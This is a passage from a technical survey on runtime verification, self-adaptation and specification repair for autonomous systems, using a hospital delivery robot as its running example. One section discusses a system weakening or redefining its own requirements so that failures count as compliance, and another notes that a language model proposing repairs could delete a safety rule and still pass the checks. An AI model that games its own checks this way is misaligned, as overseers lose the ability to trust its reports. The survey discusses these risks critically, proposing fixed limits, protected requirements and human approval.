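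Some of the principles concern how the machine monitors itself. It should detect when an action hasn't had the expected result and check its record for similar cases. Marron and colleagues mention a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that fell in a 2015 competition, apparently because it stepped out of a vehicle that was still moving. If it had sensed the motion or its own shaking, it might have waited. The same ability could let the stuttering car detect that it had slowed down at that corner several times without getting round it.

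The machine should also have several ways to finish or abandon a task. A taxi that can't reach its destination should take its passenger to a station or call another taxi. A car could also take cues from other road users. If one lane is empty and the next has a long queue, the empty lane is probably blocked. At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, the car could follow the human drivers around it, though this works badly if most of the cars nearby are driverless and waiting for an answer.

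Other principles need more caution than the list suggests. Marron and colleagues recommend *probing*, in which a robot examines an unknown object with its cameras and perhaps pushes it gently. This is sensible for an empty cardboard box on a factory floor, but after a collision with a person, the car must not make even a small movement to see what happens. Probing therefore needs a safety condition, such as using sensors alone until the machine has ruled out that the object is a living thing.

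The advice to ask for help also leaves out how many machines might ask at once. Marron and colleagues list good questions for the designer, including whether to contact a person or a machine, whether the helper should be nearby or remote, and what information the helper needs, but none about the number of simultaneous requests.

The evidence for the principles is thin. Marron and colleagues compiled them from discussions with scientists and professionals, then extended them after a workshop for students at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They offer examples but no experiments, and call the list preliminary. Auto GCAS gives some indirect support, since it checks its own components before acting, tells the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and lets the pilot interrupt it. But it has one well-understood task and usually a trained human on board, so its record doesn't show that the same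 features would help a robot in a crowded hospital. A fairer test would compare two versions of a robot, one built with a given principle and one without, by counting the harmful outcomes of each in a set of situations that neither team of developers had seen. Until somebody does this, the list is most useful as a set of questions for a design review.

Marron and colleagues want machines to accept unrequested help, so that a passer-by can warn a vehicle of danger or a control centre can halt it. This is one of the cheapest measures, and it would have helped with the infectious spill. The robot's proofs, monitors and backup controller all rest on the assumption that the liquid is water. A nurse who knows it is infectious and sees the robot rolling towards it can prevent the contamination if the engineers have put a stop button within her reach.

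## Updating the model and recomputing the guarantees

A fallback or a nurse's stop button deals with the immediate danger but leaves the robot's model unchanged. If the brakes are permanently worn, the robot will keep needing its fallback until somebody corrects the model and works out which guarantees still hold. In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) propose that software do much of this itself while running.

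The proposal expresses the designers' claim as *S*, *D* ⊨ *R*, meaning that a system built to the specification *S* fulfils the requirements *R* as long as the domain assumptions *D* hold. This is close to the assume-guarantee form of the braking proof. The proposal covers changes in *D*. Changing the requirements of a running system is a separate problem.

Here *D* consists largely of numbers, such as how often a component fails. The model is typically a Markov chain, a state diagram in which each transition has a probability that depends only on the present state. Quantitative verification uses this model to compute how likely the system is to reach a given state, or how much of a resource, such as time or energy, a task will use on average. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM do this calculation.

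### The self-adaptation loop

Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while it is running. Its controller usually runs a loop called MAPE, in which it monitors the system and updates the model's numbers, analyses whether the requirements still hold, plans a new configuration if they don't, and executes the plan.

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues illustrate the loop with a medical service that analyses patients' data and raises an alarm after 12 per cent of the analyses. The analysis fails 0.15 per cent of the time and the alarm 4 per cent. No more than 0.5 per cent of analyses must lead to a failed alarm, and the model gives 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04, or 0.48 per cent. If the alarm's failure rate rises to 4.2 per cent, the result is just over 0.5 per cent, and the controller looks for another alarm provider. Patients can also raise the alarm themselves, so if those alarms start to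 fail, the controller can switch providers before any alarm that follows an analysis has failed.

Engineers can check every configuration beforehand if there are only a few. Tamura, Villegas and colleagues (2013) point out in *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* that this is infeasible when there are very many, and that an adapted system may then reach a state nobody foresaw or verified.

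### A formula worked out in advance

Take a delivery that the hospital robot may attempt more than once. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, ends in a retry with probability *r*, or fails for good with probability *f*. After a retry the robot is back where it started, so the probability *P* that it delivers in the end satisfies *P* = *p* + *rP*. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

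*P* = *p*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(*p* + *f*).

The hospital requires *P* to be at least 0.97. Then conditions in the corridors get worse:

| | *p* | *r* | *f* | *P* | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.978 | met |
| After drift | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.952 | violated |

If the drop in *p* had only led to more retries, *f* would still be 0.02 and *P* would be 0.976, which is enough. A monitor that tracked only the success rate of single attempts would then raise a needless alarm.

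Deriving such a formula is called parametric model checking. A program analyses the Markov chain at design time with symbols in place of the numbers, which can take a long time for a large model. At run time the robot only has to insert its latest estimates into the formula, which here takes one addition and one division. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues describe the computation needed for this step as negligible whatever the size of the system. For some complex models no program can extract a formula, so the model checker has to run again after each change. An incremental method has made these reruns up to 100 times faster by reusing results for the parts of the model that the change doesn't affect.

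The formula also helps engineers decide what to measure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), an overview of the field, calls this a form of sensitivity analysis, and Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi apply it to running software in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*. At the robot's original values, a rise of one percentage point in *f* lowers *P* by about one point. A fall of one point in *p*, with *f* unchanged, lowers *P* by only 0.02 points. So the robot needs a good estimate of *f*, but that outcome is the rarest of the three and takes the longest to measure.

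### How long drift goes unnoticed

The robot has to estimate the probabilities by counting how its attempts end. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, set out the usual Bayesian rule, which mixes the old estimate with the new data:

new estimate = *n*₀/(*n*₀ + *n*) × old estimate + *n*/(*n*₀ + *n*) × observed frequency.

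Here *n* is the number of new attempts, and *n*₀ is the number of attempts that the old estimate counts for. A large *n*₀ protects the estimate from chance fluctuations, but it also delays the recognition of a real change. If the new data match the drifted probabilities exactly and the robot makes 50 attempts a day, the delays are as follows:

| *n*₀ | Attempts until *P* falls below 0.97 | Time | Medicines not delivered meanwhile |
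|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 1 day | 2 |
| 1,000 | 514 | 10 days | 21 |
| 10,000 | 5,136 | 15 weeks | 205 |

Throughout this period the runtime check reports that the requirement holds, because it calculates correctly from out-of-date inputs. Months of good service also lengthen the delay, because they add to *n*₀.

A small *n*₀ makes *P* sensitive to chance failures. When *n*₀ is 100, two permanent failures in the first ten attempts push *P* below 0.97, which happens about 1.6 per cent of the time even when nothing has changed. A compromise is to count only the most recent attempts. With a window of 1,000, the robot recognises the drift after about 340 attempts, however long it has been in service.

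Before the first delivery, the old estimate has to come from people, who seldom know the probability of a single transition. Gerasimou and Zhao start from quantities that people can observe, such as how often a whole task succeeds, and search for transition probabilities that reproduce them. One observation is often not enough to determine these probabilities. In their model of a fruit-picking robot, the robot completes 80 per cent of its tasks if picking fails 20 per cent of the time and it retries after 56 per cent of those failures. It also completes 80 per cent if picking fails 30 per cent of the time and it retries after 79 per cent of those failures. The average duration distinguishes the two cases, because it is 3.7 seconds in the first and 4.6 seconds in the second. In tests with one unknown transition probability, the method's average estimates of duration and energy use were within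 0.004 of the reference values. The method is used only at design time, and its results are the starting point for the runtime updates.

When apparent drift is a regular change in conditions, such as corridors getting crowded at visiting time, engineers can let *p* depend on the hour instead of re-estimating it twice a day. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025) presents an exact verification method for Markov models whose probabilities are outputs of machine-learning models, with healthcare as its main application. The proof takes the learned function as given, so engineers still have to check that the function predicts well.

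### ENTRUST

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, turned the loop into a complete development method called ENTRUST. It has five stages at design time and two at run time. In the version they built, the stages are:

1. Engineers model the controller by completing ready-made templates for the four steps of the loop. They also write a Markov model of the system and its surroundings, with symbols for the values they don't yet know.
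2. They check the controller models with UPPAAL for nine general properties, for instance that the controller never gets stuck and completes every plan it starts. They also check the application's own failsafe rule.
3. They enter this evidence in a standard assurance argument and leave placeholders for the evidence that is still missing.
4. They load the controller models into a tested virtual machine, which executes them directly, so nobody has to translate them into code.
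5. They install the system, preferably in its failsafe configuration.
6. In operation, the controller runs the loop and uses PRISM to check the alternative configurations.
7. After each change of configuration, the controller fills in the placeholders of the assurance argument.

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the sea. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. The controller checks all 147 configurations, each of which pairs one of seven combinations of active sensors with one of 21 speeds. Among those that meet both requirements, it picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. If it finds none within 2 seconds, the vehicle must stop.

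| Degraded sensors | Configuration chosen | Measurements per 10 m without adapting |
|---|---|---|
| none | sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 m/s | at least 20 |
| 3 | sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| 2 | sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| 2 and 3 | sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s | 7 |

A vehicle that kept all three sensors on would take enough measurements but would always exceed the energy limit. The controller also has to switch idle sensors on briefly from time to time, because otherwise it would never detect that a degraded sensor had recovered.

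In the other study, a currency-trading system chooses between two providers for each of six services, which gives 64 configurations. At least 90 per cent of its runs must succeed, and the services may take no more than 5 seconds in total. When the reliability of the market-data provider dropped from 97.6 to 90 per cent, the controller switched to a more expensive one that was 99.5 per cent reliable. This left the system more reliable than required, so the controller also replaced the provider of economic analysis with a faster, slightly less reliable one. Replacing only the market-data provider would have missed that saving. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the system places no orders.

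The design-time checks took less than 12 minutes per property. At run time, checking all the configurations took under 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and under 2 seconds for the trading system, which is close to the deadline. The time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or providers. With five providers per service, there would be 15,625 configurations. Checking each configuration took up to 30 milliseconds in the smaller system, and at that rate checking them all would take almost eight minutes. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

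ENTRUST was also tested in 30 simulated experiments for each number of sensors from three to six, with random costs and energy figures, and the controller always found a valid configuration when there was one. But the controller read each sensor's new measurement rate directly, so these experiments don't show how ENTRUST performs when it has to infer a slow drift from a few failures.

### An assurance argument completed in operation

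The top claim of ENTRUST's argument is that the system always satisfies its requirements. Two claims support it. The first is that the current configuration satisfies the requirements, and the second is that the controller will switch to another suitable configuration after a change. Each requirement has a separate claim below these two, with its evidence.

Before deployment, engineers can complete the underwater vehicle's claim about stopping, because UPPAAL has shown that the controller obeys the stopping rule in every configuration. The claims about measurements, energy and cost depend on how fast the sensors are working, so they start with placeholders. When the controller switched to sensors 1 and 2, it added that configuration and PRISM's results to the argument. The controller stores every version of the argument, so auditors can later see why the vehicle was using a given configuration.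 Where regulations call for human supervision, an operator can read the argument before approving a major change.

One of the supporting claims is that the engineers have identified the relevant ways the system can fail. In ENTRUST, this claim rests on ordinary requirements engineering, and the runtime evidence does not support it. The argument could therefore be complete and up to date while a delivery robot was spreading an infection, if the engineers had not identified that risk. The method also assumes that the requirements and the system under control are correct.

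Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues themselves judged the finished arguments against published principles for assurance cases. They acknowledge that ENTRUST would need evidence from industrial use before anyone could take it to a regulator.

### Unforeseen conditions as changed probabilities

A ship may meet traffic outside its operational design domain. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) treats such an event as a change in the probabilities of moving between known situations. In the paper's example, a situation combines the density of each of two types of nearby vessel (none, low or high) with the shortest time to a collision (short or long), which gives 18 situations. Each situation is a state in a Markov chain, which also has states for failures.

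At run time, the program re-estimates the transitions and computes the risk of failure from the present situation. If the risk is over the limit, the program blocks the situation that exceeds the limit by the most, deleting every transition out of that situation. It then recomputes the risks and repeats the process until all the remaining situations are within the limits or it has blocked four. In simulations that randomly disturbed the probabilities, this removed the violations in 14 of 20 cases.

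The guarantee depends on a separate argument that stopping is safe, because in the model a ship in a blocked situation stays there for ever and cannot fail. A real ship would carry out a crash stop, and another vessel could still hit it. The limits in the trial were also extremely loose. One allowed any probability below 95 per cent of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations. The study shows that the loop can run and repair a violated property, but no shipping authority would accept that property.

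None of the disturbances changed the list of situations. If the ship met a vessel of neither type, its sensors would have to classify the vessel as one of the two or miss it.

### A state that the model lacks

Re-estimation can hide that a state is missing from the model. If the delivery robot's log shows 190 retries over 1,000 deliveries, the robot made 1,190 attempts, so its estimate of *r* is 0.16. According to the model, the chance of a delivery needing more than three attempts is *r*³, or about 4 in 1,000.

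In fact the retries all come from one ward, which now locks its door in the afternoon. Nineteen deliveries arrived while it was locked, and each needed ten retries. The estimate of *r* is still exactly right as an average, but the model predicts that only 4 deliveries will need more than three attempts, and 19 did. If the hospital has a rule about late medicines, the robot's guarantee for that rule is wrong by a factor of almost five. More data of the same kind will only narrow the estimate around 0.16. The model needs a new state for the locked door, in which an attempt nearly always ends in a retry.

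The robot's records can reveal this gap, because if the Markov chain were correct, a retry would be no more likely after nine retries than after none. But the robot records the delivery with the infectious spill as a success, so the spill goes undetected and the robot's estimate of *p* rises slightly.

### Learning the structure as well as the numbers

Some methods learn the states and transitions themselves. In automata learning, a program feeds inputs to a system, observes the outputs and builds a small state diagram that matches them. It then looks for an input for which the diagram predicts the wrong output, and adds states until it finds none. The classical proof that this produces the right diagram assumes a reliable way to tell whether such an input exists. Engineers can only search for one by testing a real robot, and a state that no test reaches will not appear in the diagram.

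Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues list model learning among the open problems. In early work, they inferred how software components behave from their inputs and outputs. The method worked on Java data structures, but it relied largely on the assumption that components behave regularly, which is much less justified in a hospital corridor.

Later work attaches guarantees to learned monitors. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) adds a verification step to automata learning, checking the learned monitor against a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states an observer can only infer from signals. For example, the robot might have to infer that a door is locked from its own repeated retries. The check is only as good as the hidden Markov model, and extending it to very long or unlimited runs is still future work.

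*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves that its learned monitors converge to an ideal monitor. In the experiments they were more accurate and cautious than the alternatives, especially those that used no model. Convergence takes data, so a newly installed monitor can still be wrong. A robust Markov model allows for this by keeping a range for each probability instead of a single value. If 20 of the delivery robot's first 1,000 attempts failed permanently, the estimate of *f* is 0.02, but a 95 per cent range extends to about 0.029. With *p* at 0.90, the single estimate meets the requirement that *P* be at least 0.97, but the top of the range gives a *P* of 0.969. A cautious controller would wait for more data before assuming the requirement is met.

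Engineers can make a similar allowance for an unobserved transition. If some type of permanent failure has not occurred in *n* independent attempts, its probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 attempts, this bound is 0.003. If the other estimates are exact, *P* is then at least 0.90/0.923, or 0.975, even if such a failure exists. After 300 attempts, the bound is 0.01, and *P* could be as low as 0.968. So a guarantee of this type can still hold when the model omits a transition, provided that future attempts resemble past ones and that the robot's log records the failure as a failure.

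## Changing the specification of a running system

Better estimates of how often the robot's attempts fail don't help when the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification assumes that a ward door opens after the robot calls it by radio, but one evening the door stays shut. The controller was not designed for this case, and because the assumption is false, the specification permits anything the robot does next.

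Engineers can treat such a failure as the start of a cycle. The robot's monitor reports the false assumption, a person or a program revises the specification, an algorithm computes a new controller from it, and the robot switches to that controller while running. The robot then works under the revised specification until the next failure.

The engineers write the assumption as □(*waited* → *open*), where *waited* is true once the robot has been calling for a minute. No monitor could detect a violation of □(*call* → ◇*open*), which says that a called door eventually opens, because it sets no deadline. The engineers also write two guarantees. The delivery rule, □(*order* → ◇*deliver*), requires the robot to deliver every order eventually, and the door rule, □(¬*open* → ¬*drive*), forbids it to drive at a closed door.

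### Controller synthesis as a game

Controller synthesis treats a specification as the rules of a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment first sets the variables it controls, such as whether the door is open, and the robot then sets its own, such as whether it calls or drives. The robot wins if the whole play satisfies the specification, and a controller is a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Here the robot wins by calling for a minute and then driving through. If the engineers delete the assumption, the environment has a winning *counter-strategy*, keeping the door shut forever, so the specification is unrealizable.

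For specifications in full LTL, solving this game can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Most practical tools therefore use a fragment called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification contains conditions on the start, conditions on every step, and conditions that must hold again and again. Both the environment and the system have conditions of each type, and the recurring ones form the implication

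(□◇*a*₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇*a*<sub>m</sub>) → (□◇*g*₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇*g*<sub>n</sub>).

If the environment repeatedly makes each assumption *a* true, the system must repeatedly make each goal *g* true. For each goal in turn, the algorithm finds the states from which the system can either force progress toward it or wait for something the environment is assumed to do repeatedly. A system that waits forever still meets the specification, because the environment has broken an assumption.

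*Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) states that the restriction reduces the running time from doubly to singly exponential in the number of yes/no variables. *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024) gives the running time as *O*(*n*³) for *n* states. These bounds are compatible because each new variable doubles the number of states. Twenty variables give about a million states, and the cube of that is about 10¹⁸, so the tools work on formulas that describe sets of states.

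GR(1) leaves out some of LTL, but it covers most of the patterns engineers commonly write, according to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language built on GR(1). Developers have used GR(1) for robots and device drivers, and *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a small robot built this way.

### Falling back to weaker assumptions

The quickest response to the shut door is to switch to another controller that is already prepared. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman et al., 2014) proposes a stack of controllers, each with its own model of the environment and its own goal. Controllers in higher tiers assume more about the environment and can achieve more. In the paper's warehouse example, the top tier delivers complete orders, the middle tier delivers orders containing at least one product, and the lowest tier only puts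 supplies into storage.

For the hospital robot, engineers might write these tiers:

| Tier | Assumption | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the door opens within a minute | deliver to the ward |
| 2 | the door may stay shut, but somebody staffs the night desk | hand the medicine over at the desk |
| 1 | nothing about doors or staff | keep the fire exits clear |

All the models track events as they happen. When something occurs that the tier 3 model doesn't allow, such as a door still shut after a minute, the robot drops to the highest tier whose model is still consistent with what has happened.

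The lower controller takes over in the middle of a task, so the higher controller's earlier decisions must not have made the lower goal impossible. Suppose the robot needs 20 per cent of its battery to reach the night desk. A tier 3 controller designed in isolation might wait at the door until only 10 per cent is left, and tier 2 would then fail as well. D’Ippolito and colleagues therefore require a higher controller to do only what the controllers below it allow. They point out that a higher goal that implies the lower one isn't enough, because two controllers may pursue the same goal by different routes. In practice, engineers compute the lowest controller first and use it to restrict the one above.

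The robot can also return to the higher model. It works out which states of that model are compatible with what the lower model has recorded, and looks for a controller that works from all of them. In one example, a robot that carries objects between two places had lost track of its position. The new controller could start by trying to put something down, because the robot could learn from the result whether it was at the right end of the room.

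D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that the robot meets every goal up to the tier whose model the environment follows, provided the software reacts faster than its surroundings change. They don't measure how the method scales. Engineers must write all the tiers beforehand. Beneath these is an automatic tier that allows any behaviour and guarantees nothing, and the robot ends up there if nobody anticipated the failure. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to automated planning, where a single computed policy handles assumptions that fail one after another.

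### Relaxing a requirement within limits

Delivering to the night desk abandons the original goal. Sometimes the robot could still reach the ward by another route, but later than the hospital wanted, so its specification must state how much lateness is acceptable. This is easy to write in signal temporal logic, which attaches times and numerical limits to the temporal operators. The engineers change ◇<sub>[0,10]</sub>*deliver* (deliver within 10 minutes) to ◇<sub>[0,20]</sub>*deliver*.

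RELAX, a requirements language from 2009, lets engineers describe and quantify partial satisfaction of requirements. *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2017) uses fuzzy logic to score each requirement from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (completely acceptable). When several requirements apply, the overall score is the lowest individual score.

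Suppose a delivery scores 1 up to 10 minutes, and the score then falls evenly to 0 at 30 minutes. The robot can take a detour at normal speed, which takes 20 minutes, or at high speed, which takes 14. High speed in a corridor has a low score of its own:

| Detour | Lateness score | Speed score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal speed, 20 minutes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| high speed, 14 minutes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

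The robot should take the slower detour. The zero at 30 minutes is a fixed limit, because a robot that arrives after that has failed whatever its other scores. The door rule should have no intermediate scores.

Morse and colleagues applied the method to a home-care robot like the one in their earlier study. They added 9 battery margins to the 10 time limits and 6 speed limits, which makes 540 specifications. The model checker took 10 to 60 seconds for each, so checking them all in sequence would take 1.5 to 9 hours. That is acceptable at design time, and a robot could store the results. The scores are the designer's subjective judgement. Morse and colleagues tried two curves for the same speed requirement, and a different curve can change which option ranks first.

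### Learning a new assumption from the failure

Tiers and scores both cover failures that engineers expected. Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, let a program revise the specification from a failure that nobody expected. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, develop the method further. The procedure has four steps:

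1. Take the recorded run and find the assumptions it violates.
2. Weaken those assumptions until they permit the run.
3. Check whether a controller exists for the new specification. If one does, stop.
4. If not, compute a counter-strategy and extract a play in which the environment wins. Weaken the guarantees until they permit that play, and return to step 3.

Georgescu and colleagues weaken a formula in three ways: by adding a condition before the arrow, by adding an alternative after it, or by changing "now" to "eventually". They compare the results with a simpler method that only deletes formulas. Applied to the door, these give four revisions:

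| Revised assumption | What happens to the guarantees |
|---|---|
| deleted | the robot must give up either the delivery rule or the door rule |
| □(*waited* ∧ ¬*night* → *open*) | both survive if the specification also assumes that night ends, but the medicine waits until morning |
| □(*waited* → *open* ∨ *fault light*) | the delivery rule needs an exception for faults |
| □(*waited* → ◇*open*) | both survive, but the medicine may wait indefinitely |

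Deleting a rule is the worst option, since a robot without the door rule may drive into the door. Buckworth and colleagues report that their program found a usable specification in almost all benchmark cases but returned only one per case. One specification, for a circuit that shares a data bus between two clients, assumed that nobody ever locks the bus. When that assumption failed, the program deleted it along with the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues show that the circuit can keep all its rules if the specification instead assumes that the bus keeps becoming available.

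Neither that repair nor the "eventually" repair for the door has a deadline, so if the door is welded shut, the program will never get another failed run to learn from. Engineers who allow this kind of weakening should give the weakened specification a new, longer deadline.

The program can use only the variables already in the specification, so it can identify night as a cause only if one of them represents night. Even then, a run recorded at night doesn't prove that the hour was the cause. The infectious spill wouldn't start the process, because the robot's run through it violates no assumption.

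Georgescu and colleagues prefer repairs that keep the strongest guarantees and, where those are equal, the strongest assumptions. Many other researchers, including Chatterjee and colleagues, look for the weakest assumption under which a controller still works. Georgescu and colleagues argue that an assumption weakened too far permits behaviour nobody has observed, and that later repairs may then give up guarantees unnecessarily. For example, deleting the assumption after one failure at night would make the robot plan for doors that stay shut at noon. But a strong assumption is likely to fail again sooner, so the argument is most convincing where revisions are easy and a failure between them does little harm.

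Revising a specification is slow at present. In five case studies, the program always found a better specification than deletion did, but it had to examine a great many candidates. It went through 4,571 specifications to find one for a mine pump, a case with only three variables (high water, methane and the pump). Georgescu and colleagues say that this takes too long for use at run time, and suggest computing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can predict, though this would give up much of the original purpose of handling failures they did not predict.

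*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) repairs the specification while the system runs, inside a shield that corrects a learning program's actions. It tested this on the mine pump and on the Atari game Seaquest. The learning programs kept near-optimal scores and obeyed the specification perfectly, while fixed controllers often scored much worse. These are small problems, and accepting the first adequate repair takes less work than searching for the best one. The learning software also needs careful setup, because its configuration heavily affects how well it works, as Alrajeh, Benjamin and Uchitel note in *Adaptation 2.0*.

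A language model could take the learner's place in this cycle, much as Zheng and colleagues propose for drafting requirements. It might draw on the fact that hospitals lock some doors at night to suggest a variable that the specification lacks. The checks in steps 2 and 3 would work the same way on its proposals. They test only whether the new specification permits the failed run and has a controller, so both would accept a proposal to delete the door rule.

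### Changing over in the middle of a task

Suppose the engineers approve a revision under which the robot takes night-time orders to the night desk. The robot is standing at the ward door with a medicine a nurse ordered under the old rules. A controller synthesised from the new specification alone starts with no orders outstanding, so it could follow every new rule while the robot carried that medicine around all night.

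Computer networks have the same problem. *Morpheus* (Saur, Guha and colleagues, 2015) describes a network controller that holds a firewall's list of blocked machines. If an operator stops the old controller and starts a new one, the list can disappear, and traffic from those machines may get through. Both versions may be correct on their own, so the changeover needs its own specification.

*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) derives part of that specification automatically. Its logic, LiveLTL, splits the old requirements at the moment of the update. Standing rules such as "deliver every order" stop creating new duties, but existing duties pass to the new controller. If a nurse has ordered a medicine and the robot hasn't delivered it, the new controller must eventually do so (◇*deliver*). A small monitor runs beside the old controller and tracks which duties are open. Standing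 prohibitions also lapse, so the new specification must repeat the door rule for it to keep applying.

Engineers can compute an update for one recorded run, or a universal update that works whenever it arrives. In the worst case, both are as expensive as ordinary LTL synthesis. Finkbeiner and colleagues tried them on small benchmarks with an ordinary computer, and these are some of the results:

| Change | Combinations of open duties | Combinations that allow the update | Time for the new specification alone | Time for a universal update |
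|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: visit each place once → patrol them all | 6 | 6 | 0.68 s | 0.68 s |
| Satellite relay: 1 → 2 base stations | 4 | 4 | 16.26 s | 17.23 s |
| Load balancer: 2 → 4 workers | 7 | 7 | 0.72 s | 0.75 s |
| Arbiter that grants only on request: 2 → 3 clients | 11 | 6 | 5.30 s | impossible |
| Protocol receiver: size 2 → 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.43 s | impossible |

Inheriting the duties took little extra time, but it made some updates impossible. For example, the new version of the arbiter may grant access only to clients that have asked for it, and a request made before the update doesn't count. If such a request is still open, the old duty requires a grant that the new rule forbids. The update could go ahead in 6 of the 11 cases, so the operator can wait until the old requests have been dealt with.

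Waiting doesn't help if the ward door is permanently locked. The new controller inherits the duty to deliver to that ward and cannot fulfil it, so the synthesis tool rejects the update that was meant to solve the problem. Someone therefore has to decide when the robot may cancel an old duty.

Dynamic controller update lets engineers specify that decision. In the version that *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) applies to drones, the controller swap can happen at any moment, so a function maps each state of the old controller to a starting state in the new one. After the swap, the system must eventually stop following the old specification, reconfigure itself and start following the new one. Engineers write a *transition requirement* for the time in between, and the synthesis algorithm must satisfy it along with the other requirements. For the hospital robot, it could allow the robot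 to drop an old order only after a member of staff has taken the medicine, and forbid it to change rules while standing in a doorway.

### Adding rules as separate scenarios

Engineers can also extend behaviour without rewriting the existing specification. In scenario-based programming, which Harel, Marron and others developed, each rule is a separate small program, called a scenario. At every step, each scenario lists the events it requests, waits for and blocks. The system then carries out an event that some scenario requests and none blocks.

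The robot might start with two scenarios. One requests "drive to the ward" after every order, and the other blocks driving while the door is shut. After the evening at the door, the engineers can leave both unchanged and add a third, which requests "go to the night desk" when the robot has waited a minute.

New rules can still conflict with old ones. Suppose an older scenario blocks every destination except the ward until the robot has delivered its medicine. At the shut door, the new scenario blocks the way into the ward and the older one blocks the way to the desk, so the robot stops. A model checker can find this conflict in advance by searching the combinations of scenarios for a state in which every requested event is blocked. This search won't find conflicts that leave the robot able to act but produce a bad result, such as shuttling between the ward and the desk because two scenarios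 keep requesting different destinations. To find those, engineers also need to check another property, such as that every medicine eventually leaves the robot.

Scenarios can also be combined with synthesis. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe earlier work that computes an update in the form of a sequence diagram and switches to it once the system reaches a safe state. A robot stuck at a door may never reach such a state.

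### Whether a system can define its failures away

A robot that is allowed to weaken its requirements could make every failure count as compliance. In the extreme case, it would replace all assumptions and guarantees with "true". Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that this meets their formal definition of a repair, since the resulting specification permits the failed run and any controller satisfies it. *Goal Controller Synthesis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2023) argues that systems should nevertheless be able to change their goals when this is unavoidable, as people do. A hospital might accept this when a door is locked, but not if the robot extended its deadline after every late delivery.

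A repaired specification can appear to keep every guarantee and still be impossible to satisfy. The mine pump must run when the water is high and must not run when there is methane. The engineers had assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but they did. Georgescu and colleagues report that their final specification keeps both guarantees in full. But when the water is high and there is methane, the first guarantee requires the pump to be on and the second requires it to be off, so no controller can satisfy both. They also discuss a more useful revision, which limits the first guarantee to high water without methane. This guarantee is weaker, but it lets operators know what the pump will do when both conditions occur.

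One reply to the objection is to set fixed limits. Georgescu and colleagues describe an approach that assigns a cost to each error and requires the system's errors to cost less in total than *k* times the environment's. If a stuck door and a late delivery each cost one point and *k* is 3, the system may make at most 29 late deliveries when ten doors stick. Such limits have to be set relative to the original specification, because if each revision could extend the previous deadline by 20 per cent, five revisions would extend a 10-minute deadline to almost 25 minutes.

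Designers can also protect some requirements from revision. Alrajeh, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Adapting Requirements Models to Varying Environments* requires certain goals that don't depend on the environment to hold both before and after the change. If the door rule is protected, a program that has deleted the assumption about the door can give up only the delivery rule. If the hospital protects the delivery rule as well, no controller can satisfy both rules, and the robot has to use its fallback and call someone. This is the right outcome because the failure stays visible. However, this method protects only the requirements that someone thought to write down.

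Human approval can cover what the protected list leaves out, but only if the person understands the choice. Georgescu and colleagues doubt that the people responsible for a large industrial system know it in enough detail to rank its guarantees. They consider it an advantage that their program reduced 17 preferred repairs of the mine pump to one, so nobody had to choose. For a safety requirement, it seems better to have a person choose. The program could show a nurse or an engineer what the revision newly permits, for example "the medicine may stay on the robot until morning". The robot can stay in a lower tier while it waits for the answer.

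Even with these replies, a series of individually reasonable revisions can make the service worse. The hospital can detect this by continuing to measure deliveries against the original 10-minute deadline, whatever deadline the robot is currently using.

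## Safety arguments that continue after deployment

If the hospital accepts a revised specification for its robot, it also has to check whether the reasons for trusting the robot, set out in the assurance case, still apply. Engineers traditionally finish this document before the system goes into service, so it describes the robot and the hospital as they were then. To keep it accurate, engineers have to work out which claims each later change undermines and hear about changes that no monitor detects.

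### How an alarm removes support from a claim

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Part of the robot's case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Support | After a bed passes at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
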